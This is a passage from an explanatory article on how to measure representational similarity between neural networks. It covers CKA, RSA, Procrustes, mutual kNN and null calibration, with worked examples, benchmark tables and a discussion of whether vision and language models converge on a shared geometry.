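| BERT: deleted directions and random start | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: random seed in fine-tuning | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: random seeds in both training stages | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-14: layer and random start | 100 kinds of object | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
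| ResNet-14: random start | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes distance was never far behind the best measure, so Ding and colleagues recommended it as an overlooked baseline. The last row, which matters more for plots of vision models, shows that when ResNets differed only in their random initialization, neither CKA nor Procrustes distance gave much indication of which ones would handle corrupted images differently.

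The third row also qualifies the layer-matching test. BERT models with different fine-tuning seeds differed in behaviour, and the two measures that are more sensitive to random variation tracked those differences better than CKA did. Some of the variation that had looked like noise therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

### Changing CKA without changing the outputs

Conversely, CKA can change when the network's behaviour hardly does. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to alter a representation so that the CKA value changed while the model's behaviour stayed much the same. They found this easy in many cases and urged caution with measures of this kind.

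A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Take a layer with 51 units that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Multiply the first unit's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on that unit by 10. The network's outputs stay exactly the same. But the linear CKA between the old and new versions of the layer is

(100 + 50) / √(51 × 10,050) = 0.21

The Procrustes similarity is 0.69, and CCA stays at 1 because stretching one unit is an invertible linear map. CCA is the right measure if you only want to know whether the next layer could get the same information from both versions.

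Kornblith and colleagues argued against a measure that ignores scale, even though they knew that rescaling could leave a network's outputs unchanged. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal directions, so the sizes of the directions are not arbitrary. Gradient descent also depends on these sizes, because it learns first along the directions with the most variance. On this view, the stretched layer has a different geometry even though the network's outputs are the same.

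Both sides seem right, but they are answering different questions. A plot of models based on CKA shows how similarly the networks arrange the items. Networks that are far apart on it may still contain the same information, and networks that are close together may behave differently. *Model stitching*, which feeds one network's activations into another, tests more directly whether the second network can use them.

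### A benchmark of 24 measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far. It evaluates 24 similarity measures on six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

Two tests compared the similarity measures against differences in the networks' outputs. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, then checked whether pairs with less similar representations also differed more in accuracy or in individual predictions.

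Three more tests used groups of models trained under different conditions. In one, some groups learned from correct labels and others from partly or entirely random ones. In another, the training inputs contained an artificial clue to the correct label, which was reliable for some groups and not for others. In the third, the groups differed in how much the researchers had altered the training inputs. In each case, models from the same group should be more similar than models from different groups. The last test checked whether layers that are further apart in a network are less similar.

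These are the results for one architecture, ResNet-18, on 100 ImageNet classes. The first three rows show how well each measure separated the groups, with 1 meaning perfectly, and the last two rows are correlations:

| Test | Linear CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered training images | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
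| Distance between layers | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Differences in predicted probabilities | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Jaccard similarity is closely related to mutual kNN. It divides the number of neighbours two models share by the number that appear in either model's list.

No measure was best in every case. Jaccard similarity did best across all the vision tests, which supports using neighbours to compare vision models. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out overall.

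Small choices in preparing the data also affected the results. ReSi includes two Procrustes distances that are identical except that one first scales every representation to the same overall size. On BERT models trained with different proportions of random labels, the version with scaling scored 0.49 at separating the groups, and the version without it scored 0.86. The overall size of a representation may therefore carry information in some networks, although most measures discard it.

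The benchmark is less helpful for choosing a measure to compare a classifier with CLIP, because all its models learned classification tasks and each comparison involved models of the same architecture. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, so two models in the same group may differ in ways that a good measure should detect. Detecting whether a ResNet-18 was trained on random labels is a fair test of a measure, but nobody has shown that the benchmark's ranking of measures holds when comparing vision models with language models.

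### Why three measures agreed on 64 vision models

The choice of measure made surprisingly little difference for the 64 vision models that Ciernik and colleagues compared. They calculated the average similarity of each pair of models over the 23 datasets with linear CKA, then repeated this with RBF CKA at σ = 0.2 and with RSA using Spearman's correlation. Across the pairs, the results from both alternatives correlated strongly with those from linear CKA. The training objective was the most influential factor for similarity consistency under all three measures.

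So the broad groups of vision models are unlikely to be specific to linear CKA. But RSA is not very independent of linear CKA, because both depend mainly on the same large directions. Both gave 0.995 in the example above. RBF CKA is a more informative check because it emphasises local structure.

Several features of the study made agreement likely. The model pairs ranged from different sizes of the same model to an old convolutional network and a transformer trained on billions of captioned images. Most measures can order such extremes correctly. With a few thousand pairs and a wide spread of scores, the measures will correlate highly even if they disagree about many pairs in the middle. Averaging over 23 datasets also removes differences specific to one set of images. Ciernik and colleagues also scaled every vector to length 1, so Euclidean distance and cosine rank pairs of images in the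 same order.

The measures agreed less on finer results. Linear CKA and RSA correlated only moderately on the similarity consistency of particular groups on particular pairs of datasets. Linear CKA correlated strongly with RBF CKA at σ = 0.4 but substantially less at σ = 0.2, where RBF CKA is more local.

With linear CKA, the relations among models trained on ImageNet-1k carried over to other datasets better than those among models trained on ImageNet-21k, but with local RBF CKA the order reversed. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that a network needs more fine detail to tell apart ImageNet-21k's roughly 21,800 classes, many of them narrow, and that this detail dominates local similarity.

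Local measures also need more data. For linear CKA, 10,000 images were enough, but RBF CKA at σ = 0.2 needed 30,000 and still varied slightly more from sample to sample. A disagreement between a global and a local measure on a small probe set may therefore be partly due to sampling error.

Similarity measures are most likely to agree when the models have similar inputs, when some pairs of models are much more similar overall than others, and when global and local similarity rise together. They are less likely to agree on a vision model and a language model, which may share a few broad divisions but not the neighbourhoods within them. Disagreement is even more likely when a few dimensions dominate a representation, as Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2. The result for 64 vision models is therefore weak support for relying on one measure when the plot includes language models.

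### Aligning many models and comparing them item by item

All the measures so far give one number for the whole probe set. If CLIP and a classifier have a CKA of 0.6, they might either differ slightly on every photograph or agree on most and differ greatly on a few.

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, extend Procrustes analysis from two models to many. They first add zeros to the shorter vectors so that all the models have the same number of dimensions. The average of all the models' tables serves as a first template. The procedure then repeats two steps:

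1. Rotate or reflect each model's vectors to bring them as close as possible to the template.
2. Replace the template with the average of the rotated vectors.

The procedure stops when the template hardly changes. The final template is the *barycentre*, a kind of average geometry, and each model is mapped into that common space by its own rotation. Because a rotation preserves all the distances within a model, the procedure can't make two models look alike by distorting them.

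Saha and colleagues fit the rotations on one set of items and apply them to another. For each new item, they calculate the cosine between its vectors in every pair of models and average the results. This *consistency score* is high if the models place the item in nearly the same position. The score depends on the items used for fitting and the choice of models but, unlike a count of neighbours, not on the other test items.

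In one test, they aligned 21 supervised vision models, from AlexNet to large vision transformers, and tested the alignment on 5,000 new ImageNet photographs. For each photograph's vector in one model, they found the nearest vector in another. The two vectors belonged to the same photograph 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.02% by chance. For 12 language models and 300 new sentences, the match rate ranged from 55% to 97%, compared with 0.33% by chance.

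A rotation therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between these models. The average correlation between matching dimensions was only 0.35 to 0.53 for the vision models. Retrieval can succeed with correlations this low because the correct photograph only has to be closer than the other 4,999.

ResNets had the highest correlations and AlexNet the lowest. This may partly reflect which models were chosen. The pool contained five ResNets and one AlexNet, and a template that averages all the models will be closer to a design that appears more often. Researchers who use the method to place models should probably check whether the result changes when each family has equal weight.

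The item scores show where models agree. Photographs with high scores tended to be clear, typical examples of their category, while those with low scores were often cluttered, ambiguous or unusual. Scores were also higher for photographs that more models labelled the same way. They were not significantly related to how easily people remember, name or recognise the pictures. For sentences, the best predictor of the score was how probable the wording was.

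Saha and colleagues also found that the same photographs tended to have high or low scores whether the models being aligned were convolutional networks or transformers, supervised or self-supervised. The scores from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained ones. The choice of photographs therefore matters for any plot of models, because clear, typical photographs could make every network look more similar than difficult ones would. Ciernik and colleagues showed that the subject of the images affects the scores, and their difficulty may well do so too.

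The method can also align vision models with language models. Saha and colleagues used two DINOv2 models and two OpenLLaMA models, none of which had learned from image-caption pairs, and fitted the rotations on 800 captioned photographs. They then matched 200 new photographs with their captions and compared the results with CLIP's:

| Task | Aligned separate models | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Find the photograph for a caption | 54.0% | 52.5% |
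| Find the caption for a photograph | 41.5% | 58.0% |

With 200 items, the 1.5-point lead in the first row is a difference of three captions, so the two methods are about equal on that task. CLIP is clearly better on the other. The aligned models still did far better than the 0.5% expected by chance, which would be hard to do from broad categories alone. A system that could only recognise a caption's group and then guess within it would need more than 100 equal-sized groups to reach 54%.

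However, the procedure used 800 matched pairs of photographs and captions to find this common space, and finding one caption among 200 is much easier than finding it among millions. The experiment shows that a rotation learned from a few hundred pairs can reveal a useful correspondence, but it doesn't measure the similarity of the two kinds of model the way CKA or mutual kNN would.

### Which measure to use

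It is sensible to check a plot that includes both vision and language models with at least one global measure, such as linear CKA or RSA, and one based on neighbours. If a group appears under both, it probably doesn't depend on a few large directions. If it appears only under the global measure, as in the example with one shared direction, the models may share little more than a broad division of the inputs.

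| Question | Suitable measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Do two models arrange the whole probe set alike? | Linear CKA, or RSA with Euclidean distance | Differences in directions with little variance |
| Do they give each item the same close neighbours? | Mutual kNN at several values of k, or RBF CKA with a small σ | For mutual kNN, all distances; for both, how distant clusters are arranged |
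| Do they contain the same information up to a linear map? | CCA, with many more items than units | Which directions are large and which are negligible |
| Could a rotation turn one model's geometry into the other's? | Procrustes distance or the angular shape metric | Correspondences that require stretching, and which items cause the mismatch |
| On which items do many models agree? | Barycentric alignment, tested on new items | Correspondences that no rotation can produce, and any agreement specific to models outside the pool |

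## How high must a similarity score be to mean anything?

In the cat-and-truck example, the two models' RDMs had a correlation of 0.74. Model B's four vectors can be paired with the four items in 24 ways. Eight of these pairings give a correlation of 0.74, eight give 0 and eight give −0.74. A random pairing therefore has a one-in-three chance of giving the same correlation as the true one, so 0.74 on four items is hardly any evidence that two models agree.

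With hundreds of items, RSA gives unrelated representations scores close to zero. Several other measures still give them high scores, which rise with the *width* of the layers (the number of units in each). Reporting the highest score among many layer pairs raises the result further. Gröger and colleagues analysed both effects and proposed a correction based on shuffling the items.

### Why wide layers look alike under CKA

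Suppose two networks each represent n items with d numbers, and every number is an independent draw from the same bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Such data are *isotropic*, meaning equally spread out in all directions, and the two networks have nothing in common. Linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), and each part is easy to estimate:

- XᵀY has d² entries. Each is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, so it averages 0, but its square averages about n. The squared norm is therefore about nd².
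- XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n each, whose squares add up to dn². It also has about d² other entries, whose squares average n and add up to nd². The squared norm is therefore about nd(n + d), and the same goes for YᵀY.

Dividing nd² by nd(n + d) gives a chance level of about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks score 0.5 if each has 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 if each has 4,096. With 10,000 items, these scores fall to 0.09 and 0.29.

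In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so an item's inner product with itself is much larger than its inner products with other items. These large values fill the diagonal of each model's table of inner products and dominate it, so two models' tables look alike even if their other entries differ. RSA avoids this problem by comparing only distances between different items. A debiased version of CKA also leaves out the diagonal, and its average over shuffled pairings is exactly zero.

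Width also inflates the scores of networks that do share something. Suppose half the variance in every unit comes from a signal that both networks contain. With unlimited items, linear CKA would be 0.25. With 1,024 items, it is about 0.63 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.85 for 4,096. Gröger and colleagues proved that in cases like this the score approaches 1 as the width grows, if the number of items stays fixed.

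### Real layers have fewer effective dimensions

Trained networks usually have lower chance levels than this, because their activations vary much more along some directions than others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all possible shuffles of the items:

chance CKA = √(PRₓ · PRᵧ) / (n − 1)

PR, the *participation ratio*, measures how many directions a representation's variance is effectively spread over. If λᵢ is the variance along principal direction i, measured on the n items, then PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². It equals m if the variance is split equally among m directions, and it is close to 1 if almost all of the variance lies along one direction.

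For 1,024 items and 4,096 isotropic dimensions, the participation ratio is about 819, since 1,024 items can't vary along 4,096 directions, and the chance level is again 0.8. But if two 4,096-unit layers have their variance concentrated in fewer directions, so that each has a participation ratio of 50, the chance level is only 0.05. The two networks in the earlier example with one large shared direction have a participation ratio of 2.2. With 1,000 items their chance level would be 0.002, so width does not explain their CKA of 0.995.

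Width still matters in real networks, however. Gröger and colleagues compared models within two families, DINOv2 and the AugReg classifiers, where models differ mainly in width. On the same 1,024 Wikipedia images, the CKA that a pair could reach by chance rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

### Counting neighbours is much less sensitive to width

If two models' nearest-neighbour lists for an item are unrelated, each of the k neighbours on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being on the other, where n is the number of items. The expected mutual kNN score is therefore k/(n − 1), regardless of how wide the layers are. With 1,024 items and k = 10, this is 0.0098, or about 0.1 shared neighbours per item.

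The chance level depends on k and the number of items. Shi and colleagues point to a set of comparisons in which the number of items ranges from 123 to 10,000. With k = 10, the chance level is 0.08 for 123 items and 0.001 for 10,000, so raw scores at these two sizes aren't comparable.

| Measure | Score for unrelated representations |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | About d/(n + d) if isotropic; rises with width |
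| Procrustes similarity | Rises with width |
| PWCCA | Approaches its maximum once there are at least as many units as items |
| SVCCA | Depends little on width |
| RSA | Close to 0 at any width |
| Mutual kNN | k/(n − 1) at any width |

### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 layer pairs. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and followed the same bell curve, the highest of the 768 would typically be 3.2 standard deviations above the average. For two 12-layer models, which have 144 pairs, the highest would typically be 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

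The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper models still have more chances to score high. The inflation is slight for mutual kNN. With 1,024 items and k = 10, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001 if the items are independent, so even 3.2 standard deviations add only 0.003. The inflation can be much larger for CKA, because layers differ in effective dimension and the search can pick a pair with a high chance level.

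Gröger and colleagues tested this on artificial models with 2 to 128 layers of independent random numbers. The highest CKA between two models rose with the number of layers, even though the layers were unrelated.

### Null calibration

The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose, *null calibration*, estimates the chance level from the data. For two layers, it works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity score s for the true pairing of the items.
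2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and compute the score again. Each model's own geometry stays the same, and only the correspondence between the models is lost.
3. Repeat the shuffle K times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Sort the true score and the K shuffled scores together and find the threshold τ, which is the score at the top 5% mark. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
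5. Rescale the true score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

The formula for the last step is

calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. A raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.58 if the threshold is 0.05. The same raw score can therefore indicate quite different amounts of agreement.

The shuffles also give a p-value: (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1). With 500 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

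If a study reports the highest score among many layer pairs, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search. The researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer of one model, computes the scores for all layer pairs and keeps the highest. The same formula then gives the threshold from these highest scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for all its measures.

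### Tests on artificial data

Gröger and colleagues first tested the method on unrelated random data, with 128 to 4,096 items and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. Raw scores on most measures were too high, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The same happened with data that had far more extreme values than a bell curve produces. The method wrongly reported a relation in at most about 5% of cases, as intended.

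A correction could achieve this by setting every score to zero, so they also added a signal that both representations shared. The method detected the signal more often as it grew stronger. When they kept the signal fixed and added noise, raw scores stayed at about 0.4 to 0.6 even after the noise had drowned out the signal, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. Calibrated CKA also closely matched debiased CKA, which makes a similar correction with a formula instead of shuffles.

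On the artificial deep models, scores from the version that repeats the search stayed stable as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest score did not work, because the highest of many calibrated scores still rises with the number of pairs.

### What the correction can't settle

The shuffling method assumes that the items are *exchangeable*, meaning that if the models were unrelated, every pairing of their items would be equally likely. Frames from the same video and photographs of the same building violate this assumption. Such items resemble each other in both models, so 1,000 frames from ten videos provide far less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated frames would. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that respect the groups, for example by shuffling frames only within their own video. Shuffling this way preserves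 any agreement about which video a frame comes from, so only agreement within videos can raise the score above chance.

A significant score can also be very small. With 1,024 items and k = 10, a mutual kNN score of 0.012 would probably be significant, even though the two lists of ten neighbours would share only 0.12 items on average. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models and found significant similarity between images and captions for every pair, with both CKA and mutual kNN. Most of the p-values were close to the minimum of 0.002. Significance therefore shows that these models are not completely unrelated, but it is little help in judging which pairs are more alike.

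Calibrated scores from different measures aren't on a common scale either. A calibrated CKA of 0.2 and a calibrated mutual kNN score of 0.2 are both a fifth of the way from the threshold to a perfect score, but a perfect score means something different for each measure.

Another problem Shi and colleagues found with calibrating the best layer pair is that the threshold tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, even if the best score comes from other layers. Suppose the best CKA between a small language model and a vision model is 0.40, and no layer pair has a chance level above 0.10. The calibrated score is about 0.33. For a larger language model, the best CKA is 0.45, but one very high-dimensional layer has a chance level of 0.30, so the calibrated score is about 0.21. The larger model therefore appears less similar to the vision model, even if the layers that produced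 the 0.45 had a chance level of only 0.10.

This seems to happen in practice. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between language model size and best-layer CKA with vision models. In the LLaMA-1 family, it was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. These values are based on only three model sizes, so the exact numbers mean little, but with mutual kNN and debiased CKA, calibration changed the correlation by 0.06 or less in all four families they tested. This matters because Gröger and colleagues relied on calibrated best-layer scores to claim that convergence under global measures largely disappears.

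Calibrating each layer pair before the search didn't help with LLaMA-1, where the correlation was −0.88. Using debiased CKA or calibrating at layers chosen in advance is safer.

### Yardsticks above zero

A shuffled pairing shows what score to expect if two models have nothing in common, but not how high two good models should score. That score may be far below 1. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compares vision-language scores with those of randomly initialised networks, pairs of models of the same modality, and models trained to match images with text.

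Random networks are a useful lower reference because some similarity comes from the inputs rather than from training. Two photographs of the sea have similar colours, and an untrained network's activations can preserve some of this similarity. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, by Cui, Kumar and colleagues, describes how the similarity structure of the inputs confounds both RSA and CKA. Null calibration doesn't remove this effect, because two untrained networks given the same photographs can still score well above their shuffled pairings. A comparison between trained vision models therefore needs shuffled pairings to show whether there is any relation, and random networks to show how much of it training explains.

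Pairs of the same modality are a high reference. Herbst and colleagues used mutual kNN with k = 10 on 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. These are some of the scores:

| Pair | Mutual kNN |
|---|---|
| Shuffled pairing (expected) | 0.01 |
| SigLIP 2, images with captions | 0.079 |
| DINOv3 with Qwen3-8B, best layers | 0.143 |
| CLIP, images with captions | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, images with captions | 0.218 |
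| Qwen3-8B with NV-Embed-v2 (both language) | About 0.5 |
| Two vision models, best layers | 0.538 |

DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, and Qwen3-8B, a language model, have a similarity score of 0.143. This is about 15 times the chance level, but it means they share only 1.4 of an image's ten nearest neighbours on average. The highest-scoring pair of vision models shares 5.4. The score for DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B is about a quarter of the way from chance to that pair's score.

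A perfect score of 1 is too strict a standard for judging 0.143, since even two vision models differ on nearly half of the neighbours. Their score of 0.538 isn't an entirely fair standard either, because two models of the same type process the same photographs or captions, whereas a vision model and a language model receive different information. Wikipedia captions are also often short and noisy. On COCO and DOCCI, two datasets with better, human-written captions, the best pairs of separate vision and language models scored above 0.3.

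The scores of SigLIP 2, CLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B show roughly what training on matched images and text can achieve, but they are not an upper limit. On the Wikipedia data, SigLIP 2 scored lower than DINOv3 paired with Qwen3-8B, two models that were never trained to match each other. On COCO and DOCCI, some pairs of separately trained models scored higher than both SigLIP 2 and CLIP, but lower than Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which scored 0.407 on COCO and 0.445 on DOCCI.

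The same-modality baseline also depends on which models are compared. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that scores between vision models ranged widely, with the highest for models of the same family and the lowest for small models and models of different families. Vision-language agreement will therefore look weaker if the baseline is the score between two closely related vision models than if it is the score between two unrelated ones.

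### Agreement appears in the later layers

Herbst and colleagues also scored the similarity of each layer of one model to each layer of the other. Vision and language models were similar mainly in their later layers, and the score of 0.143 came from layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. Vision models were similar to each other within three broad ranges of depth, and most similar in the later layers. Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, a language model adapted to produce text embeddings, were most similar in their early and middle layers, while pairs of text-generating models were often most similar in later ones.

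The final layers never gave the highest score in these comparisons, and some scored far below it. One likely reason is that a final layer is specialised for its model's training task. In a language model, for example, the final layer is used to predict the next word, which need not depend on what the whole caption describes.

This isn't always true. *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) lists the best-matching layers for four pairs of models, again measured by mutual kNN but with a different k. Layer 25 of 32 in Llama3-8B and layer 29 of 40 in Llama-13B best matched a large vision model. But for RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, the best match was the last layer, layer 24.

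CLIP was another exception. On the Wikipedia data, its final image and text vectors scored 0.199, and no other pair of its layers scored higher. This is as expected, since CLIP's training directly compares those final vectors. A plot that uses only final layers could therefore exaggerate the gap between CLIP and separately trained models, many of which score higher at other layers.

Using the best layer pair for every comparison also means that a single point on the plot can represent different layers in different comparisons. For example, DINOv3 might match a language model best at layer 21 and another vision model best at layer 24. DINOv3 could then be close to both models even though those two layers are not similar to each other, so the distances on the plot might be inconsistent.

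A more consistent approach is to choose one layer per model using a separate set of images, then use that layer for every comparison. Another is to plot several layers of each model as separate points, which shows whether a model's position depends on the choice of layer.

The number of dimensions matters less than the layer. When Herbst and colleagues used PCA to reduce the language models' vectors from 1,536–5,120 dimensions to about 100, most of the agreement with DINOv2 remained, but much stronger compression destroyed it. A very wide layer's agreement with a vision model may therefore come from a small part of its space, while all of its directions with substantial variance contribute to the chance level of CKA.

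### How width can distort a plot of models

Suppose a researcher compares several vision models with 1,024 dimensions and several language models with 4,096, using 1,024 captioned images. To isolate the effect of width, suppose also that all the representations are isotropic and completely unrelated. If the distance is one minus the score, linear CKA gives:

| Pair | Raw CKA | Raw distance | Calibrated distance |
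|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Vision model and language model | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Two vision models | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The uncalibrated plot would show a tight cluster of language models surrounded by vision models, with each vision model closer to the language models than to other vision models. A reader might conclude that vision models are converging on the structure of language, although no two of these models have anything in common. Similarly, within one modality, larger models could gather in the centre of a plot just because they are often wider.

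Calibration removes the pattern because it divides each distance by 1 − τ and caps the result at 1. The thresholds here are close to the raw scores, so the distance between two language models grows about fivefold and the distance between two vision models about doubles. But in mutual kNN, every pair has nearly the same threshold, so calibration multiplies all the distances by nearly the same number, which hardly changes a t-SNE layout.

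Huh and colleagues computed distance as the negative logarithm of the score, which is infinite for a calibrated score of 0, so a calibrated version of their plot would need a different formula. But their raw scores were mutual kNN scores, so differences in width can't explain why the capable models lie close together.

Width is also unlikely to explain the groups in the 2021 plot, because Devillers and colleagues correlated RDMs. It could affect the plots by Ciernik and colleagues more, because they used linear CKA. With 10,000 images, however, two unrelated layers of 1,024 units would score at most about 0.09, and less if their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The risk is greater for their smaller datasets, where the same layers would score higher by chance.

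## Do vision and language models share a geometry, or only coarse categories?

Some researchers think the modest agreement between models such as DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B is an early stage of convergence on a single geometry. Others think vision and language models agree on little beyond broad categories, such as animals or buildings. The scores on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs are consistent with both views, so researchers now disagree about how the scores change with more items, better captions and newer models.

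### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world.

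Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for just a few. Larger networks should also be better at finding the best representation, if one exists, and a bias towards simple solutions should keep them from learning many different ones.

They also give a mathematical argument about what the shared representation could be. It uses *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

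PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Suppose a dog is present in 10% of moments, a leash in 5%, and both in 4%. If they were unrelated, both would be present in 0.5% of moments, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(4/0.5) = log 8, or about 2.1. Some contrastive networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues show that the best solution for such a network makes the inner product of two observations' vectors equal to the observations' PMI plus a constant. If every event has exactly one image and one description, these frequencies are the same for images and text, so a vision model and a language model would arrive at the same inner products.

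Real captions leave things out, and this can change the PMI if what they omit depends on what else is in the scene. If writers omitted half of all leashes at random, the PMI of "dog" and "leash" would stay the same. But suppose they mention only a quarter of the leashes that appear with a dog, because those go without saying, and every leash that appears without one. The word "leash" then appears in 2% of captions and alongside "dog" in 1%, so the PMI falls to log 5, or about 1.6. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only if images and text lose no information.

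One test of the idea used colours. One layout of colours came from how often they appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and two more came from language models' vectors for 20 colour words. All three roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception. But colour is a favourable case, because a few dimensions are enough to describe it.

### Better language models agreed more with vision models

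The main evidence comes from the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, on which Huh and colleagues compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision transformers, including classifiers, MAE, DINOv2 and CLIP. For each pair of models, they took the highest mutual kNN score among all pairs of layers, with k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting web text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

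Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is a reasonable defence of mutual kNN, but it means the evidence covers only part of the hypothesis, because a shared statistical model of reality, at least in the form they derive, would also fix the similarity between an orange and Bill Gates.

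The highest score Huh and colleagues found was about 0.16, and they leave open whether the gap between that and a perfect score is noise or a sign of major differences. Some of the gap may exist because images and text can convey different things. Words may never capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech." Huh and colleagues suggest that agreement is capped by the information the two inputs share and by the capacity of the models, and that this cap "might or might not be practically important." As a first test, they had a language model shorten detailed descriptions of photographs to various lengths, and the longer versions gave higher scores.

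### Mapping pictures onto words

Li and colleagues had already found a similar trend with a different method. They tested their Procrustes mapping from images to words on classes left out of the fitting, ranking 79,059 candidate words and phrases by how close they were to each mapped class. In the best case, from a ResNet-152 to the language model OPT-30B, a correct name was among the 100 nearest candidates for 64.1% of the classes. Picking candidates at random would achieve 0.15%, and a mapping that used only word length and frequency achieved 0.6%. Within each model family, larger language models did better, with no sign of levelling off.

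A hit among the nearest 100 words doesn't require much detail, though. Li and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of that size as roughly a coarse semantic class. In one of their examples, "carabiner" is the fifth-closest word to the mapped images of a carabiner, a metal clip used by climbers, after "clamp", "wrench", "screwdriver" and "socket wrench". The nearest word was a correct name only about 5% of the time, but that rate would have been about 0.6% if the mapping had found the right group of 100 words and ordered them at random. The mapping therefore seems to preserve some distinctions within a class, but not enough to identify most objects.

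Labels explain part of the result. The ResNets, trained to classify images, matched the language models best, and MAE, trained without labels, matched them least. But MAE did far better than the baselines, and the test left out the 1,000 classes the ResNets had trained on. Ambiguity lowered the scores. The success rate was 57.2% for names with one meaning and 25.4% for names with four or more, probably because averaging a word's vectors over many sentences blends its meanings.

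The mapping also depended on known pairs of images and words. A few hundred pairs were enough to beat the baseline, but none of the existing algorithms that Li and colleagues tried could find the mapping without any pairs. If the two geometries had been nearly identical, this should have been easier.

### The Aristotelian version

In 2026, Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and corrected the scores by shuffling the items. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity score with vision models:

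| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Capability accounts for 74% of the variation in linear CKA before calibration and 20% after. Calibration changes almost nothing for mutual kNN. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Two models with the same geometry must give each item the same neighbours, but two models that give each item the same neighbours can still differ in geometry.

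The claim that global convergence disappears is less certain than the claim that neighbourhoods are shared. Shi and colleagues showed that calibrating the best layer pair can itself distort the trend. For debiased CKA, they found that calibration hardly changed the trend within families of language models, while Gröger and colleagues found that the trend vanished across many pairs. The two studies conflict, possibly because they used different models.

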